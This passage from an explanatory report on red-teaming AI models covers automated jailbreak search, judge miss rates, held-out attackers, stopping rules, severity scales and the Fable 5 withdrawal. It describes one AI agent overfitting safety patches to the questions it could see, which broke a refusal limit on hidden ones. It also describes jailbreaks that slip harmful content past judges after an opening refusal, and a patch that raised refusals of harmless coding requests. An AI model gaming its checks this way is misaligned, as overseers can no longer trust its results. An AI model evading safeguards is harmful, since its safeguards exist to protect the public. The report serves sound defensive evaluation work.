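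*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes this system, called Anvil, in detail. Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, and each one adapts to the target's replies. In one bounty, human testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on eight biosecurity questions. They found a serious jailbreak for one question and weaker ones for three. Anvil tried the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers. It found a more severe jailbreak than the humans had in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026), the comparison was with the best human submissions, and Anvil needed 24 to 48 hours.

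Human testers still found attack strategies that Anvil missed. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the human and Anvil attacks into 54 kinds of strategy. Humans and Anvil shared 30 kinds, 18 came only from humans, and six came only from Anvil. The Anvil-only strategies had a higher median score than the human-only ones, 0.65 against 0.38, but a developer who tested with Anvil alone would have missed a third of the 54 kinds.

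The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both sides missed. Ecologists who catch animals twice estimate the whole population by multiplying the two catches and dividing by the overlap. Humans found 48 kinds and Anvil found 36, so the estimate is

48 × 36 / 30 ≈ 58,

or about four kinds that neither found. This is probably too low. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, but some strategies are easy for anyone to find, and researchers can give Anvil strategies to start from. The estimate also depends on how Claude grouped the attacks.

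Anvil was most revealing when Anthropic used it to test patches. Anthropic wanted to stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning, and it measured successive classifiers in several ways:

| Measure | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
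| The same, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Replaying old attacks suggests that the classifiers became almost 80 times better. But when Anvil could adapt, it needed only three to three and a half times as many requests, and half its sessions still succeeded. The results are compatible because a patch can block nearly every recorded attack and still leave others that an adaptive attacker can find. The drop in real traffic shows that the work helped against people trying to extract the reasoning. Anthropic made other improvements over the same period, so it doesn't credit the whole drop to Anvil.

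Anthropic also found that Anvil gets better as its underlying model does, so a comparison that was accurate in October may understate what Anvil can do with the next Claude.

### Finding out why a new attacker succeeded

Suppose the company brings in a held-out attacker after its clean fifth round, and the newcomer gets private data out of the email assistant on 24 of 2,000 attempts. The company could simply patch again, but the right response depends on why the loop missed these attacks. More than one of these causes may apply:

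| Possible cause | How to check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak search | Give the loop's attacker far more computing power and attempts | It begins to succeed too |
| Narrow attacker class | Compare the new attacks with the attacker bound | They use a channel, skill or budget outside the bound |
| Patches fitted to known attacks | Run the new attacker on the assistant from round one | Its success rate has barely fallen since then |
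| Judge errors | Have people reread round five's recorded failures | Some of them were successes |
| Changed system | Rerun the loop's attacker on the version now in use | It succeeds again |

If the search was weak, the company's claim was wrong, because an attacker within the stated bound can do better than the loop's own attacker did. The human testers in the GPT-5.1 comparison searched weakly in this sense, since GPT-Red beat them in the same scenarios. If the class was narrow, the claim may have been correct but covered too little.

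The rules of a test can narrow the class of attacks it covers without anyone noticing. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, outside experts reported getting past the safeguards in 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model they tried. Anthropic disqualified nine of these because the experts had used other, less protected models to write or run some of the attack code. That rule is sensible for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker has no reason to follow it, so a company worried about the final harm should count all 11.

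### Patches that work only on known attacks

A patch can fail on new attacks because it fits only the attacks its writer has seen. Developers check for this by withholding some test cases from whoever writes the patches.

Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, give a small example. They took a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose refusals had been removed and asked an AI agent to make it safe again. For 12 hours, the agent could repeatedly check its work on 338 questions. It could use another 337 only after choosing its final version. One rule was that wrongful refusals must not rise by more than five percentage points.

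On the hidden questions, harmful help fell from 470 of 663 judgments to one. But wrongful refusals rose from none to 25 of 348, or 7.2 percentage points, so the chosen version broke the rule. The agent had picked a version that looked acceptable on the questions it could see. A model graded each answer three times, so the 663 judgments cover 221 questions and are not independent. Both sets of questions also came from the same two public collections, so passing would have shown little about attackers who use other methods.

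Overfitting isn't inevitable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat methods that 28 experienced researchers had each spent up to eight hours developing. But these agents were working on broad, well-measured problems, and a filter rule written to stop 16 particular emails is less likely to generalise.

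A team can measure how well its patches generalise by running the held-out attacker on both the first and last versions. Suppose the success rate of the loop's attacker falls from 12% to zero, as in the email example. If the held-out attacker's rate falls from 9% to 1.2%, the patches also stopped most of its successful attacks. If it falls only from 1.5% to 1.2%, the patches did little except stop the attacker they were built for. The team needs both measurements because the held-out attacker's final rate is 1.2% in either case.

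### Correcting for a judge that misses successes

Suppose that the judge misses 30% of successful attacks, regardless of their kind. If the true success rate is p, the log will show successes at a rate of only 0.7p. A clean round of 2,000 attempts then limits 0.7p, not p, to 0.15%:

p ≤ 0.15% / 0.7 ≈ 0.21%.

The same correction raises the 0.23% limit, which allows for the five versions the company tested, to 0.33%. If the breach rate is at the limit, the chance of at least one breach in 100 tries rises from 21% to 28%.

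The company can't estimate the judge's 30% miss rate from the 320 successes recorded in rounds one to four, because the judge caught all of them. It needs successes it knows about without relying on the judge, such as fabricated leaks added to the logs before the judge reads them. If the judge misses 15 of 50 planted leaks, the true miss rate could be about 42%, and the limit would become 0.26%.

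HackAgent's panel of judges has a similar limitation, because it rereads only the answers that a faster judge has already flagged. Franco notes that the panel can therefore remove false alarms but can't recover successes the faster judge missed, so the reported success rates are lower limits. The panel did help against false alarms, upholding only 15.5% of the flagged answers for one attack on Opus 4.8.

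Even good judges disagree about what counts as harmful. Across 6,840 flagged attempts, the share that each of Franco's five judges called harmful ranged from 20% to 66.5%. Opus 4.8 was the least robust model when one or two votes were enough to count an attempt as harmful, but Fable 5.1 was the least robust when three or more were needed. A developer who chose the voting rule after seeing these results could therefore choose which of the two models ranked last.

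Dividing by 0.7 also fails if the judge misses particular kinds of success. In a sample of confirmed successes that Franco read by hand, about a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content anyway. A judge that read only the opening lines could miss nearly all of these. If an attacker succeeded only in this way, the log could show no successes whatever the true rate, and correcting for the average miss rate would not reveal the problem.

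Liang and colleagues checked their judge more directly. Three security researchers labelled 100 answers from ARES's first round and agreed with every "safe" verdict the judge had given. If about 36 of those answers were judged safe, as the 63.5% discovery rate suggests, up to 8% of "safe" verdicts could still be wrong at 95% confidence. At that error rate, the judge would miss about 5% of harmful answers, which would hardly affect the limit. But the failures left after the repair were more ambiguous, so a check on first-round answers may overstate the judge's accuracy in later rounds.

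The automated grader in the Constitutional Classifiers demonstration refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if rerun. That is small for a contest where people could resubmit, but larger than the 0.15% that a clean round is supposed to rule out. A refusal to grade should count as a missing result, never as a failed attack.

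### When the tested system is no longer the one in use

A loop can produce accurate results about a version that nobody uses any more. Anthropic's prototype classifiers withstood 3,000 hours of attack, but the company had good reasons not to deploy them. The version it showed the public had different settings, so it needed its own test.

An update can also make a model safer in one respect and less safe in another. In Franco's tests, tree search succeeded on 10.2% of child-safety requests against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1, but the success rate of a single persuasive rewrite across all requests rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. A team that retested only tree search on child-safety requests would have missed that increase.

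Part of that difference may come from the test itself. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model, so both the target and the attacker had changed. He therefore trusts the direction of the difference more than its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the difference came from the change of attacker. Companies should keep old versions of their systems so that they can make such comparisons.

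### Designing a held-out-attacker test

A held-out test is only as good as the separation between the people who patch and the people who attack. For the email assistant, it could work like this:

1. Before the loop starts, a separate team chooses the held-out attackers. They should use different methods from the loop's attacker, such as another model family, a different kind of search and human experts, but respect the same attacker bound.
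2. The teams agree on the number of attempts, the judge and the result that counts as a pass.
3. When the loop ends, the company freezes everything that could affect the result, including the model, its instructions, filters, tools and reasoning budget.
4. Each held-out attacker practises against the frozen system, within the bound.
5. The testers then freeze the attacker and count its successes over a fresh batch of attempts.
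6. People check a sample of the judge's verdicts, and the testers plant some known leaks to measure how many it misses.

Practice matters because the company wants to know about attackers who adapt. An attacker that sends only emails prepared for another assistant is no different from a fixed list of emails. If the bound assumes that outsiders get no feedback, the attackers should practice on a similar system instead of the real one. Otherwise, they will be stronger than the attackers the company claimed to cover.

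The patching team can know the attacker bound, the number of attempts and the pass mark. It should not see:

- the held-out attackers' prompts, strategies or training data;
- which models, tools or people are attacking;
- the particular emails, files and secrets in the test;
- results for individual attempts or scenarios;
- the judge's explanations.

Even a short remark such as "it failed on calendar requests" shows the team where to add a filter. The next result will then overstate the assistant's general resistance to attacks. A pass or fail alone reveals less, but if the tests are repeated, the team can still try patches until one passes. The company therefore has to limit the number of tests or divide its allowed error among them, as it does for new versions.

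Outside testers can lose their independence in the same way. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute attacked several versions of Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and Anthropic used their findings to improve its safeguards. This is a good use of skilled attackers, but once a developer has patched against a team's findings, the same team using the same methods is no longer a held-out attacker for the next version.

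The number of attackers limits the conclusion as much as the number of attempts. Suppose the company could pick five attackers at random from all those it worries about, and all five failed. At 95% confidence, up to 45% of the others might still succeed. With 20 attackers the limit is 14%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59. Another million attempts by the original five would not lower the 45% limit. Public contests are valuable partly because they bring in many people. The 183 testers who failed to break the prototype classifiers would support a limit of 1.6% if they were a random sample of the attackers Anthropic worried about and had worked independently.

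When a test fails, keeping the attacks secret conflicts with fixing the product. If the assistant is already handling staff email, the testers can't withhold a working attack to preserve their experiment. They should give the developers the details, let them patch the product, and treat that attacker as part of the loop from then on. The company then needs a new attacker for the next final test, so it should keep several in reserve and avoid using them all on early versions it expects to fail.

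## Deciding to stop, stating the claim and reopening the loop

The company could keep hiring held-out attackers indefinitely, but each one would cost money and delay the release. At some point it has to compare what another round would prevent with the added expense and delay.

### When another round is worth its cost

Another round is worth running if it would reduce the expected loss by more than the cost of testing plus the cost of any extra refusals. Suppose one more round, with its patch, would cut the chance of a serious leak from 2% to 1.5% a year and cost $30,000. If a leak would cost $5 million, the half-point cut is worth 0.005 × $5 million = $25,000, so the company should stop. If a leak would cost $50 million, the cut is worth $250,000, so the company should run the round. The round would break even if a leak cost $6 million.

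The company pays for the test once but pays for extra refusals every year. Suppose $10,000 of the $30,000 is for testing and $20,000 is for a year of extra refusals. At a $5 million loss, the patch then saves $5,000 a year after the cost of refusals, so it takes two years to cover the cost of the test. A company whose attacker bound covers only three months has little reason to expect a patch to keep working for two years.

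Red-teaming alone can't establish the 2% figure, because the company also has to estimate how often attackers appear. At the 0.23% limit from round five, an attacker with 100 tries has up to a 21% chance of success. If one such attacker appears every ten years on average, the risk is at most about 2% a year.

Lowering this figure doesn't always make anyone safer. If the company had planned 2,830 attempts for round five and all had failed, the limit would have been 0.16% and the yearly figure 1.5%, even though the assistant was the same. The rule therefore needs best estimates of the risk before and after a patch, not upper limits. Testing without patching prevents losses only if the results could change a decision, such as whether to release.

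The answer also depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose a leak would cost the company $5 million and its customers another $45 million, and an extra $30,000 round of red-teaming would prevent $250,000 of expected harm. Only $25,000 of that harm would fall on the company, so a company that ignores its customers' losses will stop.

The rule fails for catastrophes. If a failure would cost $50 billion, a round that lowers the yearly chance of one by one in a million is worth $50,000, so the rule recommends it. But nobody can distinguish an improvement that small from none. Even showing that an attack succeeds less than once in a million attempts takes about three million attempts with no successes. The decision therefore depends on a guess about the size of the improvement, and a slightly different guess would reverse it. Averages are also a poor guide when one failure could bankrupt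 the company or kill many people, since savings in other years can't make up for it.

For losses like these, the company should first set a maximum risk, then weigh costs only among options that stay below it. If testing can't show that the assistant stays below the maximum, the company should remove the dangerous ability or restrict who has access to it.

### How severity changes the threshold

An attack success rate counts a leaked lunch order and a leaked payroll equally. To separate minor weaknesses from serious ones, Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in 2026 with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and it scores each one on four points:

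- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Reviewers can raise a level if they think the score understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

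The draft doesn't assign losses to the levels or specify when red-teaming should end. The table adds invented losses that grow fivefold from one level to the next and applies the cost rule to a $30,000 round.

| Level | Invented loss | Smallest cut in yearly risk that justifies the round |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 (low) | $1 million | 3 percentage points |
| CJS-2 (medium) | $5 million | 0.6 points |
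| CJS-3 (high) | $25 million | 0.12 points |
| CJS-4 (critical) | $125 million | 0.024 points |

A developer could therefore release a system with a few known CJS-1 weaknesses but keep patching after a single CJS-3 finding, even one that rarely works.

Multiplying these levels by a probability risks double counting, because ease and discoverability already partly measure how likely an attack is. For example, a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, which lowers its level. If the developer then multiplies that level by a low probability of anyone finding the jailbreak, it counts the difficulty of finding it twice.

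A level can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic describes a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak is CJS-0. Discoverability can also rise overnight if someone publishes a technique that only the developer and a trusted reporter knew. A developer that left a weakness unpatched because of its low score should check the score again after such a publication.

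### From test results to a limit on harm

Severity levels describe individual weaknesses, but a developer deciding on a release needs an argument about the whole system. Engineers in other industries call this a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard. The paper separates cases that rely on a model's inability to cause harm from cases that rely on safeguards. An attack-and-patch loop provides evidence for the second kind.

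Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant adds no more than a chosen amount, T, to expected yearly harm:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests like those a novice would need to make.
2. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each person has completed after each hour of work. It adds time for every account ban they would have received.
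3. The developer calculates how much longer a harmful project would take with the safeguards in the way.
4. Experts estimate how long novices would persist, which turns the delay into a change in expected harm.

Expected yearly harm is the number of attempts a year, multiplied by the damage from a success and by the average chance of success. The assistant's contribution is the harm expected with it minus the harm expected without it. (The paper's formula for the harm without the assistant uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

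Suppose, for example, that ten novices a year attempt a project that would cause $100 million in damage if it succeeded. With an unprotected assistant, the project takes 60 days, 30% of the novices persist that long, and 10% of those who persist succeed. Expected harm is 10 × $100 million × 30% × 10% = $30 million a year. Now suppose the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards adds 120 days, and only 5% of novices would persist for 180 days. Expected harm falls to $5 million a year. If expected harm without the assistant would be $1 million, the assistant adds $4 million, which is acceptable if T is $5 million.

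Under this argument, a system that everyone can eventually break may still pass if breaking it takes long enough. But the result is sensitive to figures that red-teaming can't supply. If 10% of novices would persist for 180 days, the assistant adds $9 million and fails. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that choosing a cautious value for every parameter could produce false alarms.

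Their developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T, but the red team keeps working afterwards. If the estimate starts rising towards T, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to exceed T after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was short enough. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't work for harms that happen quickly. The email assistant could leak a file in seconds, so responding within a month would be too late.

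Deciding to stop patching one version is therefore separate from deciding to stop searching for attacks. OpenAI released hardened versions of Atlas while it kept looking for new attacks.

### What company policy and EU rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no condition for ending red-teaming. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, commits the company to red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence for "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks" that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, but this relative standard does not quantify the remaining risk.

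Anthropic recommends that all AI developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably include a strong case that jailbreaks can't defeat the safeguards reliably and for long. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. Every three to six months, it must publish a report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate.

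Anthropic used to specify controls in more detail but found the lists too rigid. The policy acknowledges that, under the flexible standard, developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to a stopping rule. Developers of the most advanced models can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories identify and analyse a model's serious risks, then decide whether these are acceptable. If not, they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

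The loop has an exit condition, but each developer defines "acceptable" for itself. The developer must justify its definition and leave a safety margin, for instance in case its tests didn't bring out the model's full abilities or attackers get around the safeguards. The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" but sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and it allows a risk estimate as loose as "moderate".

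The obligations continue after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for going ahead. They must also give independent evaluators access to released models, and may not train on those evaluators' tests without permission. The training restriction helps the evaluators remain held-out attackers.

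The Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety chapter applies only to model developers, so a company that builds an email assistant on one of their models has to write its own rule.

### Writing down the claim

A written claim should let a stranger work out what would prove it wrong. This is one for the email assistant, with invented details:

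| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | The assistant from round five, with version numbers for the model, instructions, filters and tools |
| Attacker class | Outsiders who control only the text of incoming emails and get no feedback. The company tested one automated attacker, frozen before the round |
| Budget | 100 emails, and one server for a day to prepare them |
| Metric | Attack success rate per attempt, where success means that private data leaves the company |
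| Limit | 0.40% per attempt, or 33% over 100 independent tries, after no successes in 2,000 attempts |
| Confidence | At least 90% |
| Judge error | The judge missed 15 of 50 planted leaks, so the limit allows for a 42% miss rate |
| Date and expiry | Tested on 1 March. Expires on 1 June, or earlier if a reopening trigger occurs |

The limit starts from 0.23%, which already allows for the five versions the company tested. Dividing by 0.58, the lowest plausible share of leaks that the judge catches, gives 0.40%. The 0.23% and the 0.58 each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

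None of the company's 2,000 attacks succeeded, but an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries could still be as high as 33%. To lower that upper limit to 5% with the same judge, the company would have had to plan a round of about 15,500 attempts and see none succeed.

The figures apply directly only to the attacker the company tested. If a held-out attacker stayed within the same bound, its results, including any failures, belong in the claim too.

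### When to reopen the loop

The company should also decide before release what would make it start testing again:

| Trigger | Effect on the old claim | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model, instructions or filters | It describes a different system | Test the new version before release |
| New tool or source of text | Attackers may have a new channel or more to gain | Rewrite the attacker bound |
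| Stronger attacker | The old search may have been too weak | Run the new attacker on the current version |
| Credible report of a successful attack | The limit may be wrong or too narrow | Reproduce the attack and rate its severity |
| Incident or near miss | The estimated risk may be too low | Contain the damage, then find out why the loop missed it |
| Faulty judge | The log may contain unnoticed successes | Reread past verdicts |
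| Much wider use | More attackers may come, and a leak may cost more | Recalculate the expected loss |
| Expiry | The evidence may be out of date | Repeat the test with current attackers |

The EU code lists similar reasons for a developer to update its risk assessment, including new tools, changed uses, incidents and better test methods. When the developer chooses to change a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For the most capable models, it generally has to provide an update at least every six months.

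Loosening a safeguard should trigger another round of red-teaming, even if nobody has found a new attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes that made a classifier block far fewer harmless biology requests than it had at launch. A test of the stricter classifier doesn't show how well the looser one resists attack.

Reopening the loop may also lead a developer to redesign its safeguards. US and UK government testers found weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers both before and after deployment. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, not just that attack.

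A single success doesn't always refute a claim. A limit of 0.40% allows four successes in every 1,000 attempts, so a tester who gets through once in 500 tries hasn't contradicted it. But if a tester finds one email that works every time, the company has underestimated what attackers in the class can do.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

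The role of a reported jailbreak is less clear. In a statement that day, quoted in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter had given no specific details of its concern. Anthropic's "understanding" was that officials believed they knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later wrote that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At a congressional hearing, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a press report about the part played by Amazon's chief executive, according to S&P Global. These accounts establish that the Amazon report came before the order and that Anthropic believed a jailbreak was the reason, but they don't include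 an official statement that it was.

Anthropic disputes that the finding was serious. In its tests, less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed the report for Anthropic without pay, thought the model was working as intended for cyberdefence. The government's technical assessment might differ.

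Of the triggers in the table, a credible report of a successful attack fits this case best. The model hadn't changed, and none of these accounts describes a victim, so a company that reopened its loop only after updates or incidents would not have reopened it here.

A severity score might not have made the finding seem urgent either. If other available models could do the same work, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. But Anthropic began drafting the severity scale with its partners after the withdrawal, and it has an interest in a scale that rates this finding as harmless. Governments also don't have to use a developer's scale. Fable 5 was unavailable for about two and a half weeks, so a developer using the cost rule should include the risk of a forced withdrawal in its losses.

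Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement, which referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for technology reaching unauthorised users. DW reported on a letter in which Lutnick said the decision followed Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments. The new classifier may have contributed to the decision, but these sources don't show that it was the deciding factor.

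The 99% figure measures resistance to one known technique. As with ARES's repaired model, that is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, so the changed system needed its own test. Anthropic says the responses that the reported technique still elicits aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The patch also made Fable 5 block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right that other models could already do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, the patch reduced harm very little in return for those extra refusals.
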